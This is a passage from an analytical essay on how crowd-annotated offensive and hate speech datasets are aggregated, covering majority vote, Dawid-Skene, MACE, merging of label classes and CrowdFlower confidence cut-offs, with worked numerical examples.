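| 10% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| 30% | 22% | 34% | 16% | 27% |
| 40% | 35% | 46% | 32% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Adding two annotators makes majority labels more consistent for fairly clear posts but does little for closely contested ones. If 40% of annotators find a post offensive, even two panels of 25 would reach different majority labels 26% of the time.

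Another problem with any-vote and unanimity rules is that their strictness depends on the size of the panel. If 10% of people find a post offensive, a panel of three will include at least one of them 27% of the time, and a panel of nine will do so 61% of the time. In a dataset like that of Davidson and colleagues, where posts have three to nine annotators, an any-vote rule would be much stricter for some posts than for others.

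In *Agreeing to Disagree*, five annotators labeled each tweet, and 28.5% of the tweets split 3-2. If only three of the five, chosen at random, had labeled each tweet, those with a 5-0 or 4-1 vote would have kept their majority label whichever three were chosen. A tweet with a 3-2 vote would have changed its label for three of the ten possible trios, so about 8.5% of all the labels would have changed.

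The overall offensive share would have changed much less, from 31.3% to 32.1%, because most of the label changes would have cancelled out. In the projection, fewer tweets are just above the majority threshold than just below it, so the changes cancel out less and the offensive share would rise from 11.4% to 12.5%. Small panels are therefore a bigger problem for individual labels than for the overall share, but they can inflate that share when offensive posts are rare.

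### Dawid-Skene: weighting annotators by their estimated errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. Weighting them by accuracy seems better, but measuring accuracy normally requires posts with known right answers, such as CrowdFlower's test questions. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates from the answers alone. They were studying errors in patients' records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

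Their model consists of the share of posts that are truly offensive and a set of error rates for each annotator. With two possible answers, those rates come down to how often the annotator flags truly offensive posts and how often they flag harmless ones. Given these numbers, Bayes's rule turns any set of answers about a post into a probability that the post is offensive.

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which the model overturns a majority vote. The version below renames the paper's two categories "offensive" and "not offensive". Annotators A and B call a post offensive, and C does not.

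| | Probability if the post is offensive | Probability if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Before any answers | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A answers "offensive" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| B answers "offensive" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C answers "not offensive" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

The probability that the post is offensive is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%. A and B often flag harmless posts, so their votes are weak evidence. C rarely misses an offensive post, and offensive posts are uncommon.

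In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the method alternates between estimating them and estimating the labels:

1. Give each post a starting probability, usually the share of its annotators who called it offensive.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates, along with the overall share of offensive posts.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability for every post, as in the table.
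4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 2, suppose A has labelled four posts whose current probabilities of being offensive are 0.90, 0.80, 0.11 and 0.10, and flagged all but the last. The probabilities add up to 1.91 expected offensive posts, of which A flagged 1.81, or 95%. The other 2.09 posts are expected to be harmless, and A flagged 1.19 of them, or 57%. The contested post, at 0.11, contributes mostly to A's false alarms. In the next round, A's "offensive" votes will count for less than they did with the 40% false-alarm rate in the table.

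An annotator who answers without reading has no influence under this method. If someone calls 90% of posts offensive whether they are or not, their answer multiplies both columns of the table by the same number, which cancels out. Annotators who read the posts but have a consistent bias are still useful. When one who flags almost everything calls a post harmless, the model treats that as strong evidence.

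### MACE: separating effort from spam

Hovy and colleagues designed a simpler model, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), to handle crowd workers who click through tasks for money. It assumes that, on each post, an annotator either tries and gives the true label, or spams and answers out of habit regardless of the post. A spamming annotator might always choose the first option, for example. The model estimates how often each annotator tries and which answers they tend to choose when they don't.

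Suppose again that A and B call a post offensive and C disagrees. A and B each try 30% of the time and, when they don't, choose "offensive" 60% of the time. C tries 90% of the time and otherwise picks each answer equally often.

If the post is offensive, the chance that A says so is 0.30 for trying plus 0.70 × 0.60 for a lucky guess, or 0.72. B has the same chance. C can say "not offensive" only by guessing wrong, which has a chance of 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.05. The product of the three chances is 0.026.

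If the post is harmless, A and B must both be spamming, with a chance of 0.42 each. C's answer has a chance of 0.90 + 0.05, or 0.95, and multiplying the three chances gives 0.168. MACE treats the two labels as equally likely beforehand, so the probability that the post is offensive is 0.026 / (0.026 + 0.168), or 13%. Like Dawid-Skene, MACE has to estimate the annotators' numbers repeatedly from their answers. It can also leave the least certain posts unlabelled if the requester prefers fewer but more reliable labels.

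Both methods do somewhat better than majority vote on many tasks that have right answers. Hovy and colleagues compared the labels from MACE and from majority vote with those of experts. MACE was right 93% of the time and majority vote 90% on whether one sentence follows from another. The figures were 94% and 93% on the order of events in a text, and 99% for both MACE and majority vote on word meanings.

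Dawid-Skene and MACE do not always beat majority vote. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2021), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, tested the methods on four real datasets. Dawid-Skene beat majority vote on three and lost on one, while MACE won on two, tied on one and lost on one. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses all three as standard baselines for new methods.

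### The assumption of one true label

Majority vote can measure opinion, but Dawid-Skene and MACE make sense only if each post has one true label. They estimate how often each annotator is wrong, which is undefined without a true label. Ustalov and colleagues state this assumption and recommend other methods for subjective opinions.

The assumption suits applying a written policy better than making personal judgments of offence. When careful annotators sincerely disagree about whether a post is offensive, both models count part of that disagreement as error. Dawid-Skene assigns a high false-alarm rate to an annotator with a low threshold for offence, and corrects their answers towards the threshold most annotators use. MACE can't represent such an annotator, because it assumes that anyone who tries is always right. It therefore treats their extra flags like spam from someone who habitually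 clicks "offensive".

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated annotators from two groups with different standards. They created 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and 500 items with five answers each. On some items the groups held opposite opinions. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two related methods all recovered the larger group's opinion well, but they got worse at recovering the smaller group's opinion the more often the groups differed. This is close to inevitable for methods that produce one label, so the simulation is little evidence of how often real groups divide this way.

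MACE's estimates of the simulated annotators' reliability had a correlation of 0.58 with their true reliability, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, the researchers' own model, which allows each group its own true label. A requester who relied on MACE could mistake good annotators for bad ones.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested MACE and other reliability scores on real annotators, using two datasets in which the spammers had already been identified by other means. One has 123 people's judgments of harmful language, and the other has 207 crowd workers' opinions about their work. The researchers removed the annotators with the lowest scores. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average answers away from those of the genuine participants, because the methods often removed dissenters and left spammers in. Most spammers answered much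 like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of clicking at random. MACE normally reweights annotators without removing them, so the damage may be smaller in ordinary use, but it would still give low scores to some of the same dissenters.

### A comparison of rules for hate speech

Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, tested how the counting rule affects a trained classifier. They used 11,021 Turkish tweets on topics such as refugees, the Israel-Palestine conflict and LGBTQ+ people. Three annotators labelled each tweet with one or more of six categories, numbered from 0 for no hate speech to 5 for threats. Each category an annotator chose counted as a vote, and the category with the most votes became the label.

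The rules differed only in how they handled ties, which affected 10% of tweets when the researchers merged the categories into "hate" and "no hate", and 13% when they kept all six. The minimum rule chose the lowest-numbered tied category and the maximum rule the highest. The mean rule took the rounded average of the tied categories, and the random rule picked one by chance. The researchers trained the same language model on each set of labels and tested each version on tweets with unanimous labels, then on a broader set that also included tweets with a clear but not unanimous winner.

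The scores below are macro F1 scores for "hate" versus "no hate". F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and macro F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores.

| Tweets used in training | Score on unanimous tweets | Score on tweets with a clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous tweets only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Clear winners only, ties discarded | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All, minimum rule for ties | 90.6 | 82.2 |
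| All, mean rule for ties | 90.6 | 82.2 |
| All, maximum rule for ties | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| All, random rule for ties | 84.1 | 81.4 |

Changing the labels of a tenth of the tweets shifted the score on unanimous tweets by seven points. On the broader test set, the maximum rule scored slightly higher than the minimum rule, and discarding ties did about as well as either. Dehghan and colleagues also tried versions that split an annotator's single vote among all the categories they ticked, but these did not consistently improve scores.

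The researchers recommend the minimum and mean rules for two classes, but these seem to be the same rule. The average of 0 and 1 is 0.5, and rounding it down gives 0, the minimum. This would explain the identical scores.

The ties are also unusual because the published formula counts an annotator who ticks two hate categories as two votes for "hate". With three annotators, a two-class tie would normally mean that two people saw no hate speech and the third ticked two hate categories. The minimum rule then gives the tweet the label that two of the three people chose. Its success on unanimous tweets could therefore be read as support for an ordinary majority vote with one vote per person.

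No counting rule did best in every test. With six categories, training only on unanimous tweets gave the best score on unanimous tweets, and the minimum rule did best on the broader set. With four categories, the maximum rule did best on the broader set, while training only on unanimous tweets again did best on unanimous tweets, with a macro F1 of 83.0 against 80.7 for the best alternative. Dehghan and colleagues write that using all the data did better in this last comparison, which contradicts their own scores.

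Each setting has only one score, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance in training. More importantly, neither test set includes tied tweets, so the experiment shows how labels for ties affect a classifier's performance on clearer tweets, but not which rule labels the tied tweets best.

### The case for majority vote

Majority vote is simple to compute, and anyone with the annotators' answers can check the result by hand. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd* defends it because it weights everyone equally and has no settings to tune. The paper also cites earlier research in which majority vote beat Dawid-Skene and similar models with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because the more complex models overfit to noise. That finding may not carry over to offensive-speech datasets, which usually have three to five annotators per post. But the complex models also have to estimate each crowd worker's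 error rate, which is difficult when the worker has labelled only a few posts.

The main statistical argument for majority vote is that random mistakes cancel out. If each annotator has an 80% chance of giving the right label and they err independently, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. This works only if annotators are more often right than wrong about the post. When most readers misjudge a post and only 40% would label it correctly, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so adding annotators makes the result worse. The tweet complaining about a sports team's racist name may be an example.

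Spam can produce the same kind of shared error. Hovy and colleagues point out that spammers often choose the first option for every item, so two of them on a panel of three will outvote a careful annotator. Test questions can catch many spammers before the votes are counted, which makes majority vote safer on jobs that use them.

If a post has no true label, majority vote must be justified by something other than accuracy. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat conflicting annotations as a problem for social choice theory, the study of how groups turn differing preferences into one decision. On this view, majority vote is attractive because it gives each annotator an equal say. That argument is weak unless the annotators resemble the people the decision will affect, and three crowd workers who happened to take the job may not.

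Even when every annotator's vote counts equally, someone has to choose how many votes are needed to label a post offensive. A platform that sends flagged posts to human moderators might reasonably act on one vote in five, since moderators can correct false alarms, while a platform that deletes posts automatically might require four or five. A simple majority is suitable when wrongly flagging a post is about as bad as wrongly passing it, but a dataset maker rarely knows whether that will be true for everyone who later uses the labels.

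## Merging the hateful and offensive classes

Researchers often ask annotators to choose among three labels and then train a classifier on two. Nithyanand and colleagues did this by relabelling every hateful tweet in the CrowdFlower dataset as offensive. Merging the classes removes any disagreement about whether a post is hateful or only offensive. It also gives a casual swear word and a call to deport an ethnic group the same label in the training data.

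### Merging before or after the vote

The label can depend on whether the researcher merges the classes before or after counting votes. Suppose three annotators label a post "not offensive", "offensive" and "hateful". Counting first gives a three-way tie, while merging first gives a two-to-one majority, so the post is labelled offensive.

In larger panels, merging the two classes before the vote can produce the opposite label from merging them afterward. If three of seven annotators choose "not offensive", two choose "offensive" and two choose "hateful", a plurality vote labels the post "not offensive". Merging "offensive" and "hateful" first makes the post offensive by four votes to three. The same thing happens in elections when two similar candidates split their supporters and a less popular rival wins.

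| Not offensive / offensive / hateful | Plurality vote, then merge | Merge, then vote | Confidence before merging | Confidence after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 1 | Tie | Offensive | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 / 2 / 1 | Offensive | Offensive | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 / 1 / 0 | Not offensive | Not offensive | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 / 1 / 1 | Not offensive | Tie | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 / 2 / 1 | Tie | Offensive | 0.40 | 0.60 |
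| 3 / 2 / 2 | Not offensive | Offensive | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With three annotators, merging the classes before the vote instead of after it affects only three-way ties and confidence scores. If two annotators agree, their answer has a majority, which merging can't change. In larger panels, merging first can overturn a plurality, but it takes at least seven annotators for "not offensive" to go from winning outright to losing outright. Merging first can add posts to the offensive class but never remove them.

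Merging the classes changes the confidence score more often than the label. When two annotators answer "offensive" and one answers "hateful", the score is 0.67 before merging and 1.0 afterwards. The scores in the CrowdFlower dataset date from before the merge, so a tweet that every annotator found objectionable can have a low score, and users can't recalculate it without the individual answers.

CrowdFlower's trust scores make exact ties rare, but merging the classes before rather than after choosing the winning answer can still change the label. If three annotators with trust scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 answer "not offensive", "offensive" and "hateful" respectively, the platform would label the post "not offensive" with a confidence of 0.90/2.45, or 0.37. Merging first would label it "offensive" with a confidence of 0.63.

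*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a smaller social network. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The vote tied on 919 posts (4.6%), with each worker choosing a different label, and the researchers left these posts out of their analysis. Later, to test classifiers for bias against particular groups, they merged the hateful and offensive posts into a "toxic" class. If they had merged the classes before voting, all 919 posts would have been labelled toxic by two votes to one, raising the toxic share from 59.4% to 61.2%.

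So the order has little effect on the overall share in this dataset, but merging removes much of the disagreement. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that 42.6% of the contested posts in HateXplain's test set are split only between hateful and offensive. Merging the two classes would make all of those posts unanimous.

If the question is whether a post is offensive at all, it is better to merge the two classes before aggregating the votes. Anyone who chose "offensive" or "hateful" has in effect answered yes, provided they regard hate speech as offensive, so their votes should be counted together.

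### How Founta and colleagues chose their classes

Researchers can also merge classes before anyone labels the main dataset, by giving annotators fewer options. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, ran trial rounds on CrowdFlower to decide which options to keep. They started with seven: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal.

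In the first round, five annotators judged each of 300 tweets. They first chose between normal, spam and inappropriate, and those who chose inappropriate could then tick one or more of the five finer labels. Most answers were normal or spam, which left little evidence about the finer labels. For the second round, the researchers took 88 tweets that annotators had largely agreed were inappropriate and collected 10 to 20 judgments of each, usually about 20. Agreement was poor this time because annotators often disagreed about which finer labels applied.

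The researchers then counted the votes each label received on each tweet and calculated the correlation between the counts for each pair of labels. A high correlation between "offensive" and "abusive", for example, would mean that tweets with many votes for one also tended to have many for the other. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how the tweets rank by their votes for each label. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < 0.05).

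| Pair of labels | First round, 300 tweets | Second round, 88 tweets | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive and abusive | 0.11 | 0.41* | Yes |
| Abusive and aggressive | 0.32* | 0.27* | Yes |
| Offensive and aggressive | −0.12 | 0.25* | Yes |
| Offensive and hateful | −0.01 | −0.13 | No |
| Abusive and hateful | −0.04 | 0.12 | No |
| Aggressive and hateful | 0.02 | −0.04 | No |

Founta and colleagues merged the offensive, abusive and aggressive labels into one class. They tried each of the three words as its name, got similar results, and settled on "abusive". They dropped cyberbullying because annotators rarely chose it and because it normally means repeated behaviour, which a single tweet can't show.

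They kept "hateful" separate for two reasons. Although annotators often confused it with other labels, votes for it did not correlate significantly with votes for any of them. Its definition was also clearer because it listed the attributes that make a group a target, such as race, religion and disability. The definitions of "offensive" and "abusive" both began with strongly impolite or rude language and profanity, which probably explains why annotators mixed them up.

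The statistical case for this grouping is weaker than the table suggests. Even the highest correlation is only 0.41, and the second-round correlation between "abusive" and "aggressive" falls to 0.01 when calculated from vote counts instead of rankings. Founta and colleagues also measured cosine similarity, which is high when two labels attract many votes on the same tweets. "Abusive" was closer to "hateful" (0.62) than to "aggressive" (0.45) on that measure in the second round. This doesn't prove that "hateful" belonged in the merged class, because frequently used labels tend to have higher cosine similarity. But another statistic could have supported a different grouping.

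Agreement rose after the merge. In a validation round, five annotators labelled the original 300 tweets as abusive, hateful, normal or spam, and at least four of the five agreed on almost 70% of them. Founta and colleagues call this a vast improvement and attribute it partly to the simpler task. They did not correct the percentage for chance. The result shows that the new options were easier to apply consistently, but not that they describe the tweets better.

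Annotators chose from the same four options for the main dataset of 80,000 tweets. At least four of five annotators agreed on 55.9% of these, and 7.5% got their label from only two votes. Some annotators still confused abusive with hateful.

### Two classes and finer ones at Yahoo

Annotators of Yahoo comments also agreed more when they had fewer options. In *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016) asked people to label comments from Yahoo Finance and Yahoo News as clean or abusive. For abusive comments, annotators also chose from hate speech, derogatory language and profanity. Both trained raters and untrained Mechanical Turk workers did the task.

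| Annotators | Question | Percentage agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | Clean or abusive | 86.7% | 0.401 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | Type of abuse | 40.5% | 0.213 |
| Trained raters | Clean or abusive | 92.2% | 0.843 |
| Trained raters | Type of abuse | 60.3% | 0.456 |

The crowd workers' kappa nearly halved when they used the finer classes. Training helped, but the trained raters still had trouble telling the types of abuse apart. Their kappa on that question was 0.456, only slightly higher than the crowd workers' 0.401 on the simpler one.

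This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because annotators could tick several types of abuse for one comment, which gave them more ways to disagree. *When Hate Meets Facts* measured that effect on its own, and alpha rose only slightly.

The gap in kappa between the trained raters and the crowd workers may also have arisen because the two groups judged different mixes of comments, since kappa is lower when one label is rare. The agreement figures imply that the trained raters split their answers about evenly between clean and abusive, while the crowd workers gave one of the two answers about 87% of the time.

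### The argument for separate classes

Davidson and colleagues argue that earlier researchers wrongly treated offensive language as hate speech. People use offensive words in many ways that express no hatred. Some African Americans use a form of the n-word in everyday conversation, and people quote rap lyrics that insult women. Some countries outlaw hate speech, so calling someone's post hateful is a serious accusation. Merging the classes would make many ordinary users look like hate speakers and make actual hate speech harder to find.

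In their data, a majority of annotators called 76% of the tweets offensive and only 5% hateful. The annotators unanimously called just 1.3% of the tweets hateful, so about a quarter of the hateful labels had full agreement, compared with about 70% of the offensive ones.

These numbers are also a reason to merge the classes, because they suggest that annotators could not apply the hateful label consistently. The 92% agreement that Davidson and colleagues report doesn't show otherwise. CrowdFlower supplied this score, and it can't be the share of unanimous tweets, which is about 66% across all three classes. If all the remaining tweets split two to one, two annotators of the same tweet would have agreed about 77% of the time, Fleiss's kappa would be roughly 0.5, and the average confidence score would be 89%. The 92% is therefore probably something close to an average confidence score.

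The classifier also often confused the two classes. It correctly labeled 61% of the hateful tweets and labeled most of the rest offensive. It wrongly labeled about 5% of the offensive tweets hateful. Because there were about 19,190 offensive tweets and only 1,430 hateful ones, that 5% came to roughly 960 tweets, more than the 870 or so hateful tweets it labeled correctly, which explains its precision of 0.44 for the hateful class.

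Davidson and colleagues also found that annotators applied the separate classes unevenly, tending to label racist and homophobic language hateful but sexist language only offensive. The researchers' definition of hate speech covers insults to members of any targeted group, so much of the sexist language could have qualified. They warn that the labels reflect social biases.

This bias becomes more serious when the offensive class is merged with the harmless class instead of the hateful one. *HateCheck* trained BERT, a language model, on Davidson data merged this way, which made most sexist tweets examples of non-hateful speech. It then tested the model on sentences that differed only in the group they named. The model classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, against 69% to 74% for the six other groups. A model trained on the Founta data, again with everything except hateful merged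 into one class, scored 52% for women and 37% for disabled people. The annotators' treatment of sexism is a plausible cause of the first model's failure, though the experiment did not test this directly.

### What a merged class contains

A merged class can be almost entirely offensive speech or about half hate speech, depending on the dataset. The Founta figures below come from the later release of about 100,000 tweets.

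| Dataset | Hateful posts | Offensive or abusive posts | Share of the merged class that is not hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1,430 | 19,190 | 93% |
| Founta | 4,965 | 27,150 | 85% |
| CrowdFlower | 2,390 | 4,800 | 67% |
| HateXplain | 5,935 | 5,480 | 48% |

The rounded percentages in the Davidson paper, 76% offensive and 5% hateful, put the offensive share of the merged class at 94%. The CrowdFlower dataset may have come from the same researchers. *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018) credits Davidson and colleagues with a set of 14,509 tweets that had the same three options and 4,836 offensive tweets, which closely matches the CrowdFlower dataset. If so, merging produced very different classes in two datasets from the same team.

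*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) looked at the definitions and examples that several datasets, including those of Davidson and Founta, give for posts that are offensive but not hateful. These mainly covered vulgar language, threats against individuals and personal insults unrelated to group identity.

A classifier trained on the merged Davidson class would therefore learn mainly to detect profanity. The sampling makes this more likely, because every tweet contains a term from the Hatebase lexicon, and the harmless ones often got in through words like "charlie" and "bird". A classifier could sort many of the tweets correctly just by telling swear words from words like these. A few words also recur often in HateXplain. Annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the three most common content words in the offensive highlights appear in 47% of offensive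 posts. For hateful posts, the figure is 30%.

Test scores may not reveal the problem. A classifier that flagged every offensive tweet in the Davidson data, missed every hateful one and raised no false alarms would have 100% precision and 93% recall on the merged class. On the merged HateXplain class, the same behaviour would give only 48% recall. Readers can therefore learn little about hate speech detection from a high merged-class score unless the researchers also report how many of the hateful posts the classifier caught.

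### When the question is about any offensive speech

Much of the argument against merging is about what to call the merged class. Davidson and colleagues object to calling offensive language hate speech. Nithyanand and colleagues called their merged class offensive, which doesn't imply hatred. Leaving out the hateful tweets would have been a mistake for their question. The review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* supports their choice by placing hate speech within the broader category of offensive language.

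Merging also lets researchers combine datasets. *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification* merges the hateful and offensive classes of both the Davidson data and HateXplain to match OLID's broad offensive class. OLID's annotators first decide whether a tweet is offensive, then whether it is aimed at anyone, and finally whether the target is an individual, a group or something else, so researchers can use the broad first label and still keep the narrower ones.

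The reply works less well if "offensive" means coarse language. In *THOS* (2023), a Twitter dataset that labels hate speech and offensive language separately, about 55% of the hate speech contains no offensive language. Hate speech isn't a subset of offensive language under those definitions, so "offensive" would be a misleading name for a class that merged the two.

Some researchers keep the classes separate. Khurana and colleagues do so because some upsetting posts deserve a flag even if they aren't hate speech, for example under a legal definition. *AfriHate* also has separate classes for hate and abuse. A platform that wanted to hide one kind of post and report the other to the police could not do so with a merged class.

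Merging the two classes is correct for a question about all offensive speech, provided the merged class is named accurately, but wrong for one about hate speech, especially when nine in ten posts in the merged class are not hateful. Dataset makers lose little by collecting separate labels for hateful and offensive posts, apart from the extra work and lower agreement, because classes are easier to merge later than to separate.

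### Reclaimed slurs, quoted abuse and hatred without swearing

*HateCheck* includes several kinds of post that should be difficult for either approach. The two BERT models were trained to separate hateful tweets from all others, with offensive or abusive tweets counted as non-hateful. The table gives the percentage of test cases each model classified correctly.

| Test cases | Correct answer | Trained on Davidson data | Trained on Founta data |
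|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hatred | Not hateful | 99% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Not hateful | 40% | 33% |
| Hate speech quoted to denounce it | Not hateful | 27% | 33% |
| Abuse of an individual, unrelated to a group | Not hateful | 28% | 55% |
| Hatred expressed with swearing | Hateful | 83% | 73% |
| Hatred expressed by implication | Hateful | 71% | 61% |

Both models almost always recognised that swearing alone isn't hateful. Advocates of separate classes would hope for this result, since the training data had thousands of tweets with swear words labelled as non-hateful, and merging the offensive and hateful classes would have grouped them with hateful tweets. But separating the classes did not solve the other problems, and *HateCheck* does not include a model trained on a merged class for comparison.

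The Davidson model averaged 40% on reclaimed slurs, but its accuracy varied widely by slur. It was right about 89.5% of the cases with a reclaimed form of the n-word and all of those with the b-word, but it got every case with "queer" or an anti-gay slur wrong. Each slur had fewer than 20 test cases, but the pattern roughly fits the training data, in which the first two words often appeared in tweets labelled offensive but not hateful. A separate offensive class seems to help when it contains enough everyday uses of a word.

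One tweet in the data on Hugging Face says that people talk badly about the ghetto but that growing up there was fun. It contains a reclaimed form of the n-word, and two annotators called it offensive while the third called it hateful. With separate classes, it is labeled offensive with a confidence of 0.67. Merging the classes makes that label unanimous, with a confidence of 1.0, which does not help people who would prefer that such posts not be flagged at all.

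People from the communities concerned may not agree on a better label. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. When agreement is this low, not knowing who is speaking and to whom matters more than whether there are two classes or three.

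More detailed output from a classifier doesn't necessarily help either. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 of these posts. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, can choose among 14 categories of harm, but it mostly assigned reclaimed and derogatory uses to the same one, hate. WildGuard, which only reports whether a text is harmful, flagged every reclaimed use. Its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, so social media posts are an unusual test. All eight models are about two years old or more.

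Separate classes clearly help when someone repeats offensive words without directing them at anyone. One tweet in the Davidson data quotes a film character swearing about stolen Tic Tacs and adds that the writer likes the film. All three annotators called it offensive. That may be fair if the question is whether the words are crude, and merging the classes wouldn't change the answer. But in a study of hate speech, the merged label would be wrong. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that rap lyrics inflate estimates of hate speech when a classifier mistakes them for it.

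Posts that quote hate speech to condemn it are harder to classify. The two BERT models misclassified about 70% of them, even though they were trained on separate hateful and offensive classes. Merging the classes makes the correct label unclear, because the quoted words are offensive but the person quoting them is objecting to them. Whether the classes are merged or separate, annotators need to be told whether to judge the quoted words or the purpose of quoting them.

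If most annotators call a politely worded racist post hateful, merging the classes labels it offensive, which is correct for the broad question of whether a post is offensive. But the classifier may miss similar posts because it learns mostly from profanity.

Keeping the classes separate doesn't prevent this. Davidson and colleagues found that the hateful tweets their classifier mistook for harmless ones tended to contain no slurs or curse words. One said that anyone who isn't an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States. The BERT models also scored lower on implied hatred than on open statements of it, where they scored 89% and 91%.

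Separate labels let developers compensate for a small number of hateful examples. *HateCheck* did this when training its Davidson model by counting an error on a hateful tweet about 16 times as much as an error on any other tweet. Someone training on a merged class could do something similar only if they still had the original labels. They would also need those labels to check how many hateful posts without swear words the classifier had missed.

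## Confidence scores and the removal of contested posts

A tweet with a unanimous vote and one with a narrow vote can have the same label. CrowdFlower's confidence score records some of the difference, and researchers can use it to drop posts that score below a chosen cut-off. Other researchers filter on the votes instead. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) lists an Algerian dataset of 3,798 YouTube comments, whose creators kept only comments on which all three annotators agreed.

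### How the platform calculates confidence

CrowdFlower's platform now belongs to Appen, a company that supplies training data for AI. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* gives this formula:

confidence in an answer = total trust of the annotators who chose it / total trust of everyone who answered

The answer with the highest confidence becomes the label. In Appen's example, eight people say whether a burrito is beef, chicken or vegetarian. The trust scores of those who answer "beef" add up to 4.4703, out of 7.2505 for all eight, so the confidence for "beef" is 0.6166. *Guidelines to Figure-Eight (CrowdFlower) Platform* describes the same calculation for the older version of the platform.

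Weighting votes by annotator trust can let a minority decide the label. Suppose seven annotators label a post. Three with a trust score of 1.0 each call it offensive, and four with a trust score of 0.7 each do not. The weighted vote is 3.0 to 2.8, so the label is "offensive" with a confidence of 3.0/5.8, or 0.52. A majority vote would have made it "not offensive". The confidence score is also higher than the share of annotators who chose the label, which is only 43%.

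If 0.7 is the lowest trust score allowed, a minority of three or five annotators can't outweigh the majority. One fully trusted annotator has a weight of 1.0 against at least 1.4 for two others, and two have 2.0 against at least 2.1 for three others. With the usual three annotators per post, weighting by trust therefore changes the confidence score but not the label, except when it breaks a three-way tie.

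Confidence measures how much annotators agree, weighted by their trust scores, not the probability that the label is right. If three annotators with trust scores of 0.7 agree, the confidence is 1.0, the same as for three with perfect scores, because the formula divides their total trust by itself.

### Whose standard the trust score reflects

The requester sets the correct answers to the test questions that determine trust scores. When the platform removes an annotator for low accuracy, it replaces their answers with other people's, according to Appen's *Quality Management*. Annotators who get a test question wrong also see the requester's explanation, as Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* describes, so they can learn the requester's standard while they work.

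Suppose a job has 20 test questions, of which 14 are clear and 6 contain mild swearing that the requester considers offensive. A careful annotator who doesn't mind mild swearing gets 14 right and has a trust score of 0.7, while one who shares the requester's threshold has a score of 1.0. The four outvoted annotators in the earlier example could all be careful people who don't mind mild swearing.

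If the requester had required 75% accuracy, the platform would have replaced those four annotators. All the annotators might then have labeled the same post offensive, giving it a confidence of 1.0. A high score can therefore mean that the job kept only annotators who shared the requester's view.

Requesters can reduce this effect by accepting more than one answer to a subjective test question, as Appen recommends, or by using only clear cases as test questions. Bazaid and Zubiaga used clear cases for 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, which native speakers labelled as sexist or not. The nine annotators got between 95.3% and 100% of the clear cases right, but the share of comments they called sexist ranged from 32.4% to 55.3%. Trust scores based on those questions would have been nearly equal, so they would not have favoured strict or lenient annotators.

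### What a cut-off of 0.70 keeps

Three equally trusted annotators can produce only three confidence scores: 0.33 if they all choose different answers, 0.67 if two agree, and 1.0 if all three agree. Cut-offs of 0.70 and 0.90 therefore both keep only unanimous posts. Nithyanand and colleagues tried several cut-offs on the CrowdFlower dataset. If every tweet in that dataset had three equally trusted annotators, a cut-off of 0.70 or 0.90 would leave about 5,450 of the 14,500 tweets.

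Some contested posts stay above the cut-off when annotators have different trust scores. If two annotators with trust scores of 1.0 outvote one with 0.7, the confidence is 2.0/2.7, or 0.74. If the dissenter had done better on the unrelated test questions and had a trust score of 0.9, the confidence would be 0.69 and the post would be removed.

The same cut-off is less strict for larger panels. The table assumes that all annotators are trusted equally and that 20% of all possible annotators would call the post offensive.

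| Annotators | Matching answers needed for 0.70 | Chance that the post stays in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 4 | 74% |
| 7 | 5 | 86% |
| 9 | 7 | 74% |

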